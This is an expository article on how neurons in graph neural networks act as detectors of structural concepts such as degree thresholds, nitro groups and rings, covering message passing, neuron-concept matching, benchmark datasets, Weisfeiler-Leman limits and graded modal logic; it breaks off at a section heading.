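# How neurons in graph neural networks detect structural concepts such as degree thresholds and functional groups

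## What does it mean for a neuron in a graph network to respond to a structural concept?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, such as a molecule made of atoms and bonds or a discussion thread made of users and replies. Chemists train GNNs to predict whether a compound is toxic, and biologists use them to tell enzymes from other proteins. A GNN computes a vector of numbers for every node by repeatedly combining that node's vector with those of its neighbours. Each coordinate of these vectors is a neuron. In trained networks, some neurons are active mainly at nodes with a property that a person can describe, such as having more than six neighbours or belonging to a nitro group. Such a property is called a structural concept, and a neuron that tracks it closely enough is called a concept detector.

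How common these detectors are is open to dispute. *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) reported strong alignment between single neurons and simple properties of nodes and their neighbourhoods. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025), however, starts from the observation that "internal channels rarely align with human concepts". The answer depends largely on how strictly one defines "align" and what one counts as a concept.

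### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. Nodes that share an edge are neighbours, and a node's degree is the number of neighbours it has. A node may also carry a label, such as the chemical element of the atom it represents.

Nitrobenzene, a convenient small example, is a six-carbon ring with a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygens) attached. Without hydrogens, its graph has nine nodes: carbons C1 to C6 around the ring, the nitrogen N attached to C1, and the oxygens O1 and O2 attached to N. It has nine edges: six in the ring, one between C1 and N, and two between N and the oxygens. C1 and N have degree 3, the other five carbons have degree 2, and each oxygen has degree 1. Morris, Kriege and colleagues (2020), in *TUDataset*, note that molecular datasets differ on whether they include hydrogens. Including them changes the degrees,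 so all six ring carbons would have degree 3.

The network starts from a vector $h_v^{(0)}$ for each node $v$, often a one-hot code of the label (all zeros except for a single one in the label's position). A message-passing layer then updates every node's vector. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write layer $k$ in two steps:

$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}^{(k)}\big(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\big)$$

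Here $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$. The first step combines the neighbours' vectors into one, and the second merges the result with the node's own vector. After $L$ layers, a node has information from at most $L$ edges away. In nitrobenzene, C4 is on the far side of the ring, four edges from the nitrogen, so in a three-layer network its vector contains no information about the nitro group.

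Architectures differ mostly in the gathering step. In the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, the layer adds up the vectors of the node and its neighbours after scaling each one down according to the degrees of the two nodes involved. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu and colleagues designed, uses a plain sum and passes it through a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron or MLP:

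$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\, h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

The number $\epsilon$ sets how much the node's own vector counts. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) proposed the GAT, which takes a weighted sum and uses a learned attention function to compute the weights from the vectors of the node and each neighbour. These choices limit which properties a neuron can detect.

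### Neurons, pooling and readout

All three architectures apply the same learned weights at every node, so it makes sense to speak of one neuron across a whole graph. The node vectors of layer $l$ form a matrix $\mathbf{H}^{(l)}$ with a column for each node and a row for each coordinate. Xuanyuan and colleagues define the $k$-th neuron as the $k$-th row. A GNN neuron therefore has one activation per node, nine for nitrobenzene and several hundred for a typical Reddit thread, whereas a hidden unit in an ordinary feed-forward network has one activation per input. A GNN neuron is most similar to a channel in an image network, which has an activation at each location in the picture.

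One can build such a neuron by hand from a layer that sums the one-hot labels of each atom's neighbours, so that one coordinate of the sum is the number of oxygen neighbours. The neuron subtracts one from this number and sets negative results to zero. In nitrobenzene, the nitrogen has two oxygen neighbours and gets the value 1, and the other eight atoms get 0. This neuron detects "next to at least two oxygens" without error, but trained neurons rarely match a concept so exactly.

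Many tasks require one answer per graph. Pooling combines the node vectors into a single vector by taking the sum, mean or maximum of each coordinate, and a readout turns that vector into class scores. (Xu and colleagues use "readout" for the pooling step.) The networks that Xuanyuan and colleagues studied have two or three layers of 64 neurons, pool by sum, and finish with one linear layer, so each neuron contributes to a class score through the sum of its activations over all nodes, multiplied by one weight for that class.

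The pooling method determines what a node-level detector measures about the whole graph. Nitrobenzene has one nitro group and nine atoms, while dinitrobenzene has two nitro groups and twelve atoms. Sum pooling of the handmade neuron's activations gives 1 for nitrobenzene and 2 for dinitrobenzene, which is a count of nitro groups. Maximum pooling gives 1 for both. Mean pooling gives 1/9 and 1/6, a proportion that also depends on the size of the molecule.

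### Structural concepts and their masks

Xuanyuan and colleagues treat a concept as a function that takes a graph and returns a one or a zero for each node, $C: \mathcal{G} \to \{0,1\}^{|V|}$. The resulting list is the concept mask. They call a concept interpretable if a practitioner could predict its mask on any graph from a description in ordinary language, such as "has exactly one neighbour".

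The concepts in this literature fall into a handful of kinds. The table shows examples with their masks on nitrobenzene.

| Kind | Concept | C1–C6 | N | O1, O2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node label | is carbon | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 0 |
| Neighbour label | next to a nitrogen | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 1 |
| Neighbour label | next to two oxygens | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 |
| Degree threshold | degree greater than 2 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 |
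| Neighbours' degrees | has a neighbour of degree 3 | 1 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 1 |
| Motif | in a ring of six | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 0 |
| Functional group | in a nitro group | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 1 |

A motif is a small recurring subgraph, such as a triangle or a ring. A functional group is a small group of bonded atoms with characteristic chemical behaviour.

"Is carbon" and "in a ring of six" have the same mask in this molecule, but their masks differ in toluene, which has a carbon outside its ring, and in pyridine, which has a nitrogen inside its ring. We can't distinguish a carbon detector from a ring detector using one molecule, so any definition of a detector has to cover many graphs.

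Researchers usually supply a list of simple base concepts and let a search combine them with AND, OR and NOT into compositional ones. For molecules, the list that Xuanyuan and colleagues used covers labels, neighbours' labels, degrees and neighbours' degrees. It has no entry for rings or nitro groups, so a formula has to approximate them. In nitrobenzene, "(next to two oxygens) OR (oxygen AND next to a nitrogen)" picks out exactly the atoms of the nitro group, but the same formula also picks out the carbon in a carboxylic acid group, which is next to two oxygens. "Next to two carbons" picks out the six ring atoms of nitrobenzene, but also the middle carbon of propane, which has no ring. When a paper reports a "ring detector" or a "nitro detector", it is worth checking whether the name comes from the formula or from a person looking at pictures of the activations.

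These are all node-level concepts, which can be true of some atoms in a molecule and false of others. "The molecule has a nitro group" is a graph-level concept, which has one value for the whole graph. One could write it as a mask of nine ones, but no neuron in a three-layer network could match that mask in general, because C4 receives no information about the nitro group. Graph-level concepts should therefore be studied after pooling. Accordingly, Pertl and colleagues train simple linear classifiers to predict node-level concepts from the node vectors, while at the graph level they take the average vector of each class of graphs.

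### When a neuron counts as a detector

A neuron's activations are real numbers and a mask is ones and zeros, so comparing them requires a threshold. Suppose a neuron has the value 2.1 at the nitrogen of nitrobenzene, 1.6 and 1.5 at the oxygens, 0.3 at C1 and zero elsewhere. A threshold of 1 gives exactly the nitro mask, while a threshold of 0.1 also includes C1.

In the strict definition of Xuanyuan and colleagues, neuron $k$ at layer $l$ is a concept detector if

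$$\exists C.\ \forall G \in \mathcal{G}.\ \forall i \in V_G.\quad C(G)[i] \approx \tau_k\big(\mathbf{H}_G^{(l)}[k,i]\big)$$

where $\tau_k$ is the thresholding function for that neuron. In words, there is some concept whose mask agrees with the thresholded activations at every node of every graph. The concept has to be an interpretable one. Without that condition the definition would be empty, since any neuron's own thresholded activations are a function from graphs to masks, and every neuron would detect itself.

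Hardly any trained neuron could pass. A set of 188 small molecules contains some 3,400 atoms, and one stray activation among them would be enough to disqualify an otherwise excellent nitro detector. Xuanyuan and colleagues call near-perfect alignment unrealistic and relax the requirement to

$$\exists C.\ \mathbb{E}_{G \sim \mathcal{G}}\big[\text{Div}\big(C(G), \mathbf{H}_G^{(l)}[k,:], \tau_k\big)\big] \approx 0$$

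where Div is some measure of the divergence between mask and activations, averaged over graphs. Their own measure rests on the overlap between the active nodes and the mask.

The relaxed version makes detection a matter of degree, so researchers have to choose how much agreement is enough. The precedent from image networks is surprisingly lenient. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored units by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the active region and the concept divided by the total area they cover together. They counted a unit as a detector if its IoU was above 0.04. The hypothetical nitro neuron, with the low threshold that lets in C1, has an IoU of 0.75 on nitrobenzene. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks much the same. The cut-off is therefore good enough for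 comparing networks, but it is a poor guide to how well the concept describes any one neuron.

### From image networks to graphs

The method began with *Network Dissection*, for which Bau and colleagues assembled images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, for colours, materials, objects and scenes. They kept the top 0.5% of each unit's activations and compared the resulting regions with the labelled ones. To test whether individual units were worth studying, they applied a random rotation to one layer of an image classifier, which keeps all the information but mixes the units together. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Concepts in that network therefore matched individual units better than random mixtures of them, but this may not be true of a GNN.

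*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended the older method by describing neurons with logical combinations of concepts. The older method labelled one unit "bullring", but when OR and NOT were allowed, the unit was found to respond to sports fields in general except football fields. Allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099, a large relative gain that still leaves most of the behaviour undescribed. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% fired for at least some unrelated things. They ran the same analysis on a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, and found neurons that tracked crude word cues.

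Xuanyuan and colleagues adapted this approach to graphs by replacing pixels with nodes. Label errors are much less of a concern with graphs, because a short program can compute a node's degree or its neighbours' elements exactly, whereas people had to label the images.

They describe their paper as the first, to their knowledge, to show that GNN neurons act as concept detectors. That seems fair for logical formulas matched to individual neurons, but chemists had come close earlier. In *Convolutional Networks on Graphs for Learning Molecular Fingerprints*, Duvenaud, Maclaurin and colleagues (2015) trained a graph network to predict solubility and displayed the molecular fragments that most activated single features. The feature most predictive of solubility responded to fragments with a hydroxyl group, a standard sign that a compound dissolves in water. The paper showed examples but did not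 score how well the feature matched the group.

Other chemists did test neurons against a list of known structures, in networks that take a table of molecular features instead of a graph. Unterthiner, Mayr and colleagues (2015), in *Toxicity Prediction using Deep Learning*, reported learned features that resemble toxicophores, the substructures behind toxic effects. According to the review *Deep Learning for Computational Chemistry* (2017), 99% of first-layer neurons in such a network were significantly associated with at least one toxicophore. Preuer, Klambauer and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Deep Learning in Drug Discovery*, checked about 650 toxicophores on roughly 12,000 molecules and found about 290 that correlated significantly with at least one hidden unit. Significance is a weaker standard than overlap because, with thousands of molecules, a small difference in a unit's average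 activation can be significant even when the unit is useless for telling which molecules contain the structure.

Most work on explaining GNNs instead marks the important parts of one input. The best-known example is GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues proposed in 2019. For a single prediction, it looks for the nodes and edges that carry the most information about the output. Preuer and colleagues similarly use integrated gradients, a method that divides the change in the output, relative to an empty molecule, among the input features. They then add up the shares for each atom. On nitrobenzene, such a method might highlight N, O1 and O2, which fits a chemist's reading of "nitro group" and "any atom that isn't carbon" equally well. The highlighting also applies only to that molecule. A concept detector comes with a description meant to hold for every graph, but the description doesn't show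 whether the neuron affects the prediction, because a neuron can match a concept perfectly and have almost no weight in the output.

### The four benchmark datasets

Xuanyuan and colleagues ran their analysis on four public datasets, each with two classes of graph. The sizes below come from *Rep the Set* (2019).

| Dataset | Graphs | Average nodes / edges | Node | Edge | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
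| MUTAG | 188 | 17.9 / 19.8 | atom | chemical bond | mutagenic to the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*, or not |
| Reddit-Binary | 2,000 | 429.6 / 497.8 | user in a thread | one user replied to the other | question-and-answer or discussion |
| IMDB-Binary | 1,000 | 19.8 / 96.5 | actor | the two appeared in the same film | action or romance |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 39.1 / 72.8 | stretch of protein: helix, sheet or turn | neighbours in the amino-acid sequence or in space | enzyme or not |

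MUTAG's molecules are usually described as all being nitro compounds. The concept "this atom is in a nitro group" is therefore true of some atoms in each molecule and false of others, and a neuron can match it well. But "the molecule has a nitro group" is true of every molecule, so it can't separate the classes on its own, though the number of nitro groups or what surrounds them still could.

The Reddit classes reflect where a thread was posted. *Shift Aggregate Extract Networks* (2017) lists IAmA and AskReddit for questions and answers, and TrollXChromosomes and atheism for discussion. In IMDB-Binary, each graph consists of an actor and the people they have worked with, so at least one node has an edge to every other node. For PROTEINS, Xuanyuan and colleagues mistakenly describe the node labels as types of amino acid. Morris and colleagues define the nodes as secondary structure elements,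 each of which spans many amino acids.

These datasets are small and old, but researchers still use them. *GraphPPD* (2025) includes all four, and *Alleviating Limited Effectiveness and Multi-Class Collapse in Deep Graph-level Clustering* (2026) builds on GIN. Xu and colleagues' GIN classified about 92% of Reddit-Binary and 89% of MUTAG correctly, but only 76% of PROTEINS and 75% of IMDB-Binary. On the last two, even a fully correct explanation of the neurons would describe a network that is wrong about a quarter of the time.

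The Reddit and IMDB graphs have no node labels, so concepts can come only from the connections. Because the network still needs a starting vector for each node, Xu and colleagues gave every Reddit node the same constant and each IMDB node a one-hot code of its degree. A neuron that detects high degree on Reddit must therefore have computed degree through message passing, while one that detects it on IMDB may only be passing on the degree already in the input.

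## Which structural properties can a neuron detect at all?

A neuron can compute a node's degree in a single message-passing layer, even when every node starts with the same vector. The weights are simple to write by hand.

### Detectors built by hand

Take a GIN layer with $\epsilon = 0$ and give every node the input 1. A node of degree $d$ adds its own 1 to the ones of its $d$ neighbours and gets $1 + d$. The MLP can then add or subtract a constant and apply the ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Two neurons built this way are

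$$\text{ReLU}(1 + d - 7) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{ReLU}(9 - (1 + d)).$$

The first is positive exactly when a node's degree is greater than 6, and the second exactly when it is at most 7, so only nodes of degree 7 activate both.

Without a constant, the neuron would be $\text{ReLU}(w(1+d))$, which is positive either at every node or at none. But a threshold chosen by the researcher can serve the same purpose as the constant. A neuron that outputs $1+d$ gives the mask of "degree greater than 6" when thresholded at 7 and of "degree greater than 2" when thresholded at 3, so its label depends on the threshold. The mask also discards the size of the activation. The first neuron above has the value 1 at a node of degree 7 and 294 at a node of degree 300, so after sum pooling, one node of degree 300 contributes as much as 294 nodes of degree 7.

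With $\epsilon = 0$, GIN adds a node's own vector to those of its neighbours, so the sum doesn't show which label is the node's own. For example, leaving out hydrogens, the nitrogen of nitromethane is bonded to a carbon and two oxygens, while the carbon of carbamic acid is bonded to a nitrogen and two oxygens. Both sums contain one carbon, one nitrogen and two oxygens, so no first-layer neuron can distinguish the two atoms. Almost any other value of $\epsilon$ makes the sums differ by giving the node's own label a different weight, although Xu and colleagues found that networks with $\epsilon$ fixed at 0 scored slightly better on test data.

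The construction is easiest in a layer with separate weights for the node's own vector and for its neighbours' sum. Let $n$ be 1 if the atom is a nitrogen and 0 otherwise, and let $o$ be the number of its oxygen neighbours. Then

$$z = \text{ReLU}(4n + o - 5)$$

is positive exactly at nitrogens with at least two oxygen neighbours. The nitrogen of nitrobenzene gets $4 + 2 - 5 = 1$. The carbon of a carboxylic acid group, which misled the simpler neuron of the previous section, gets zero, and so does the sulphur of a sulphate group with its four oxygens. This is still not quite a nitro detector, since the nitrogen in an alkyl nitrite (carbon–O–N=O) has two oxygen neighbours as well.

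Marking the oxygens of the nitro group takes a second layer. After one layer, an oxygen's vector depends only on its own label and those of its neighbours. An oxygen in nitrobenzene has one neighbour, a nitrogen, but so does the oxygen in nitrosobenzene, where the nitrogen carries only one oxygen. The two oxygens have the same inputs and must get the same first-layer vector. The difference lies two edges away, at the other oxygen. In the second layer, each oxygen receives its nitrogen's value of $z$, which is 1 in nitrobenzene and 0 in nitrosobenzene. If another first-layer neuron passes on $q$, which is 1 for oxygens, and $s$ is the sum of the neighbours' values of $z$, then

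$$\text{ReLU}(5z + 4q + s - 4)$$

is positive at all three atoms of the nitro group. At C1 it is zero, because $s$ alone would have to exceed 4.

### How far a neuron can reach

Each layer extends a neuron's reach by only one edge, so neurons can't detect some very simple properties. *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "I am red and there is a green node in the graph". No fixed number of layers can compute this property, because the only green node may be too far away. If that node is in a disconnected part of the graph, adding layers doesn't help.

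They also trained networks to detect a property of this kind, namely being a red node in a graph that contains a blue one. On line-shaped graphs, message passing with seven layers labelled 89% of the training nodes correctly. Only about a fifth of the nodes had the property, so answering "no" everywhere would have scored about 80%. On random graphs, where distances are shorter, the figure rose to 97%. A single layer with a global readout, which also gives each node the sum of all the node vectors in the graph, reached 100% on both.

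### How aggregation changes the measurement of degree

The degree detector above relies on GIN's plain sum. With a mean, a node whose neighbours all have the value 1 gets 1, whether it has two neighbours or two hundred, and further layers only repeat the same average. Xu and colleagues' mean-aggregation networks accordingly scored 50% on Reddit-Binary, no better than guessing. Supplying the degrees as input raised their accuracy to 71%, far below the 92% that summing networks reached.

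With labelled nodes, a mean over neighbours measures the proportion of each label. The nitrogen in hydroxylamine has one non-hydrogen neighbour, an oxygen, and the nitrogen in nitrous acid has two, both oxygens. The proportion of oxygen is 100% in each case, so a mean can't implement "at least two oxygens". A maximum can't either, because it indicates only whether an oxygen is present. Attention in GAT also loses the count. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (Sato, 2020) gives the GAT formula, in which the weights over a node's neighbours add up to one, so identical neighbours produce the same output however many there are.

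The GCN behaves differently from all of these. Xu and colleagues treat it as a plain mean, but the original layer of Kipf and Welling, which Geerts, Mazowiecki and Pérez (2020) analyse in *Let's Agree to Degree*, scales each term by the degrees at both ends. With constant input 1 and before any learned weights, node $v$ gets

$$c_v = \frac{1}{d_v+1} + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_v+1)(d_u+1)}}.$$

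In a regular graph, where every node has the same degree $r$, this value is $(r+1)/(r+1) = 1$ whatever $r$ is. In other graphs, it depends on how a node's degree compares with its neighbours' degrees.

| Node | Degree | Sum (GIN) | Mean | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of a triangle | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Corner of a cube | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Hub with 3 leaves | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.31 |
| Node with 7 neighbours, each of degree 20 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 0.67 |
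| Hub with 50 leaves | 50 | 51 | 1 | 4.97 |
| Leaf of that hub | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 |

Each neuron in this first GCN layer is a function of $c_v$ alone, and no single threshold on $c_v$ identifies nodes with degree greater than 6. The node of degree 7 has a lower value than the small hub of degree 3, while the large hub has a higher one. A GCN neuron that seems to detect high degree is therefore more likely to detect nodes with many more neighbours than their neighbours have. The two properties nearly coincide on Reddit, because the average degree is only about 2.3 and most users around a hub have few other links, but they could differ on a denser graph.

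Geerts and colleagues show that the scaling can also give a GCN a one-layer advantage over networks that don't use degrees in their messages, because the GCN's first layer already contains information about the neighbours' degrees. A GIN with constant inputs needs a second layer to get that information.

### The Weisfeiler-Leman limit

Some nodes have different surroundings but get the same vector from every message-passing network, however deep. The Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) test, a procedure from 1968 for telling graphs apart, identifies these nodes. It first colours each node by its label. In every round, each node takes a new colour that encodes its old colour and its neighbours' colours, including repeats. The test stops when a round no longer splits any group of same-coloured nodes. Two graphs are different if they end up with different numbers of nodes of some colour; otherwise, the test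 is inconclusive.

A round of the Weisfeiler-Leman test works like a network layer that never loses information. Xu and colleagues proved that a message-passing network can't separate two graphs that the test fails to separate. They also proved that a network with enough layers matches the test if its aggregation, update and pooling always map different inputs to different outputs, and they designed GIN to meet these conditions. Geerts and colleagues found that a GCN can be one step ahead of the test, but it still can't separate graphs that the full test can't.

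Sato gives the chemical example of decalin and bicyclopentyl, which both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈. Decalin has two six-membered rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two five-membered rings joined by a bond. Each carbon skeleton has ten atoms and eleven bonds.

All carbons start with the same colour. The first round separates two branch carbons, which have degree 3, from eight others of degree 2. The second round splits those eight into four that are next to a branch carbon and four that are not. After that nothing changes:

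| Colour | Neighbours | Decalin | Bicyclopentyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (branch carbon) | A, B, B | 2 | 2 |
| B (next to a branch) | A, C | 4 | 4 |
| C (one step further) | B, C | 4 | 4 |

Both molecules have the same number of nodes of each colour, so every message-passing network gives them the same node vectors and the same class scores. Adding the hydrogens makes no difference, because a carbon's degree in the skeleton already determines how many hydrogens it has.

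Message passing can't distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl because messages carry the properties of nodes but not their identities. In both molecules, a walk along a ring from a branch carbon through B, C, C and B reaches a branch carbon after five steps. This is the other branch carbon in decalin and the starting one in bicyclopentyl, but the network can't detect the difference. *Counting Substructures with Higher-Order Graph Neural Networks* (2020) likewise traces the limits of message passing to its inability to distinguish individual nodes.

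The concept "in a ring of six" is true of all ten carbons in decalin and of none in bicyclopentyl. Since matching atoms in the two molecules get equal activations, any neuron that detects this concept perfectly in decalin is wrong about every carbon in bicyclopentyl.

Regular graphs give more such pairs. Sato's examples are decaprismane and dodecahedrane, cage molecules that each have twenty carbons, with every carbon bonded to three others. The first contains four-membered rings and the second is made of five-membered ones, but all forty carbons get the same vector. In *Boosting the Cycle Counting Power of Graph Neural Networks with I²-GNNs*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2022) use an even simpler pair, two separate rings of length $L$ and one ring of length $2L$.

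*Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (Chen, Villar and colleagues, 2020) points out that the WL test separates almost all pairs of different graphs. A network can therefore appear to recognise rings on every graph in a dataset by using a property that correlates with them. For example, methylcyclopentane and methylcyclohexane are rings of five and six carbons with one methyl group attached. Walking around the ring from the branch carbon leads back to a carbon of degree 3 after five steps in the first molecule and six in the second. A deep enough network can distinguish the ring sizes by that spacing. If all the training molecules had a single branch per ring, the resulting neuron would look like a perfect six-ring detector but would fail on bicyclopentyl or decalin.

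An apparent ring detector in an ordinary message-passing network must therefore rely on labels, degrees or regularities of the dataset. The same applies to cycle information read from whole layers, such as the overlapping cycle directions that Pertl and colleagues found in networks with only degrees as input. In *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024) could predict the number of four-node cycles from trained networks. But all their graphs contained a three-by-three grid, a five-node "house" or both, so the only possible counts were four, one and five. A network can distinguish those cases by recognising the degree patterns of a grid and a house, even if it can't count four-node cycles in general.

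### The logic of message passing

The WL test identifies which nodes a network must treat alike, but not which properties it can compute. Barceló and colleagues determined this for properties expressible in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". Of these properties, message passing can compute exactly the ones expressible in a smaller language, graded modal logic.

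Its formulas start from node labels. One can negate a formula, join two with AND, and write $\Diamond^{\geq N} \varphi$ for "at least $N$ neighbours satisfy $\varphi$". Negation and AND also give OR, since "A or B" is the same as "not (not A and not B)". Neighbour conditions can be nested, but every step must follow an edge, so a formula cannot refer to an arbitrary node elsewhere in the graph. The language also has no names for nodes, so a formula cannot express that a path returns to its start. With $\top$ for a formula that is true everywhere, the hand-built detectors translate as follows.

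| Concept | Formula | Depth of nesting |
|---|---|---|
| Degree greater than 6 | $\Diamond^{\geq 7}\top$ | 1 |
| Degree at most 7 | $\neg\Diamond^{\geq 8}\top$ | 1 |
| Nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours | $\text{N} \wedge \Diamond^{\geq 2}\text{O}$ | 1 |
| The same nitrogen, or an oxygen next to it | $(\text{N} \wedge \Diamond^{\geq 2}\text{O}) \vee (\text{O} \wedge \Diamond^{\geq 1}(\text{N} \wedge \Diamond^{\geq 2}\text{O}))$ | 2 |
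| Has a neighbour of degree 3 | $\Diamond^{\geq 1}(\Diamond^{\geq 3}\top \wedge \neg\Diamond^{\geq 4}\top)$ | 2 |
| In a ring of six | no formula | – |

The third formula has the same shape as the worked example in *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2026), where a node must have one property and at least two neighbours with another. The nesting depth is how far information has to travel, which is why the nitrogen needed one layer and the whole group needed two.

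The proof that networks can compute all of these formulas is constructive, and it builds concept detectors in the literal sense. Barceló and colleagues assign one neuron to each part of the formula and use a ReLU capped at 1, so that activations end up as ones and zeros. The weights follow four rules:

- A neuron for a label copies that label from the node's own vector.
- A neuron for "A and B" adds the node's own values for A and B and subtracts 1.
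- A neuron for "not A" takes 1 minus the node's own value for A.
- A neuron for "at least $N$ neighbours satisfy A" adds the neighbours' values for A and subtracts $N-1$.

In nitrobenzene, the neuron for "at least two oxygen neighbours" computes $2-1=1$ at the nitrogen. The AND neuron then adds this to the 1 for "is nitrogen", subtracts 1 and also gets 1. The recipe uses a layer for each part of the formula, so it needs four layers here, while the weights given earlier needed only one. But it means that for every formula in the language, some network has a neuron that matches it without error on every graph. It doesn't tell us whether training ever finds such weights.

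The other direction is harder and uses a theorem of the logician Martin Otto. If a first-order property has no graded modal formula, then the WL test can't separate some node that has the property from some node that lacks it, so no choice of weights lets a network detect the property. Networks can also detect some properties that first-order logic can't express. For example, a neuron that subtracts the number of carbon neighbours from the number of oxygen neighbours detects "more oxygens than carbons", which no single first-order formula expresses if degrees can grow without limit. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) shows that networks with bounded aggregation, which stop counting repeats beyond a fixed number, detect exactly the properties that graded modal logic can express.

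The base concepts on the molecular concept list of Xuanyuan and colleagues are all graded modal formulas of depth two or less, and so are their logical combinations. An advantage of this list is that the search can only return descriptions that some message-passing network could implement exactly. Chemists' terms such as "six-membered ring" don't have that guarantee.

### Counting substructures

Graph-level tasks often depend on how many copies of a pattern a graph contains. A subgraph count includes every copy, while an induced count leaves out copies whose nodes are joined by edges that the pattern lacks. For example, a triangle contains three subgraph copies of the three-node path but no induced copies, because an edge also joins the two ends of each path.

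Chen and colleagues proved that message passing can't count induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. For each such pattern, they construct two graphs with different counts that the networks can't tell apart. Message passing can do subgraph counts of stars, which are patterns with one centre and any number of leaves, even with labels. The nitro pattern is a star with a nitrogen centre and two oxygen leaves. A nitrogen with $o$ oxygen neighbours is the centre of $o(o-1)/2$ such stars. An MLP can compute this number for each nitrogen, and sum pooling can add up the results. For nitrobenzene and dinitrobenzene, the total is again the number of nitro groups, but a nitrate group counts as three because its nitrogen has three oxygen neighbours.

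The negative theorem is about all possible graphs, so it does not rule out detecting the nitro group in these datasets, even though oxygen–nitrogen–oxygen is a connected pattern with three nodes. Induced and subgraph counts of this pattern differ only if the two oxygens are also bonded to each other, which hardly ever happens in the datasets' molecules.

Without labels, the only countable patterns are stars and pairs of separate edges, according to a result cited by Chen and colleagues. *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance* (2018) states that these counts depend only on the list of node degrees. For example, the number of three-node paths is the sum of $d(d-1)/2$ over all nodes. For nitrobenzene without labels it is $3 + 3 + 5 = 11$, with three paths centred on each of the two nodes of degree 3 and one on each of the five nodes of degree 2. Huang and colleagues add that cycles of any length and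 paths with more than two edges cannot be counted.

Stronger versions of the WL test colour pairs or larger tuples of nodes instead of single nodes. Lanzinger and Barceló (2023), in *On the Power of the Weisfeiler-Leman Test for Graph Motif Parameters*, determine how large the tuples must be to count any given pattern, with or without labels. Their result uses treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1 and a ring has treewidth 2. For subgraph counts, the required tuple size is the largest treewidth among all the graphs that can be made by merging nodes of the pattern that aren't neighbours.

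This explains which patterns are countable. Merging the leaves of a star gives a smaller star, which is still a tree, so single nodes are enough to count stars. Merging the two ends of a three-edge path makes a triangle, so counting these paths takes pairs of nodes. Pairs are also enough for cycles of up to seven nodes, including benzene rings. They are not enough for a ring of eight, which can fold onto four nodes that are all connected to one another, a graph of treewidth 3. Induced counts are more demanding and need tuples with one node fewer than the pattern, so counting six-membered rings without internal bonds takes tuples of five.

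### Extra features and richer architectures

One way to get past the limit is to supply the missing information as input. *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2021) notes that decalin and bicyclopentyl have different numbers of closed walks (walks that end where they began). Decalin has no closed walks of five steps, because all its rings have an even number of atoms. Bicyclopentyl has twenty, because each of its two five-atom rings gives ten, one for each starting atom and direction. Ordinary message passing combines closed walks with open ones, and the totals are the same for both molecules.

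*Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) distinguishes decalin from bicyclopentyl using edge betweenness, which measures how many shortest paths run through a bond. The bond between the two rings of bicyclopentyl lies on the shortest path for 25 of the 45 pairs of carbons, and no bond in decalin has such a high value. Distances between all pairs of atoms also distinguish the two molecules. With any such feature as input, a neuron can respond to ring structure, but part of the detection then happens before the network runs.

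Another approach gives nodes temporary identities. Subgraph networks cut out the neighbourhood of each node, mark that node as the root and run message passing inside the neighbourhood. The network can then detect when a message has returned to the root. Earlier work had claimed that one such design could count cycles of any length at each node. Huang and colleagues found that the proof of this claim confused paths with walks, which may visit a node twice. They showed that subgraph networks can count cycles of three and four nodes at each node, but no longer ones. Their I²-GNN marks the root and one of its neighbours at a time. It can count cycles of up to six nodes, and the computation it needs grows only by a factor of the node degree.

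*Weisfeiler and Lehman Go Cellular* (2021) describes CW Networks, which treat rings as separate objects. Atoms send messages to bonds, and bonds send messages to the rings that contain them. Because the network receives the rings as part of its input, a neuron that responds to six-membered rings is no more surprising than a carbon detector in a network that receives atom labels.

In *Beyond Message Passing*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop neural message passing. Their system, SymGraph, assigns an identifier to the shape of each node's whole neighbourhood and learns decision trees over the labels found at each structural position. They prove that it can separate neighbourhoods that the WL test can't. Extracting the neighbourhood already helps distinguish the two molecules above, because the atoms within two steps of a branch carbon include a complete five-carbon ring in bicyclopentyl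 but no complete ring in decalin.

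## How is a neuron matched to a concept?

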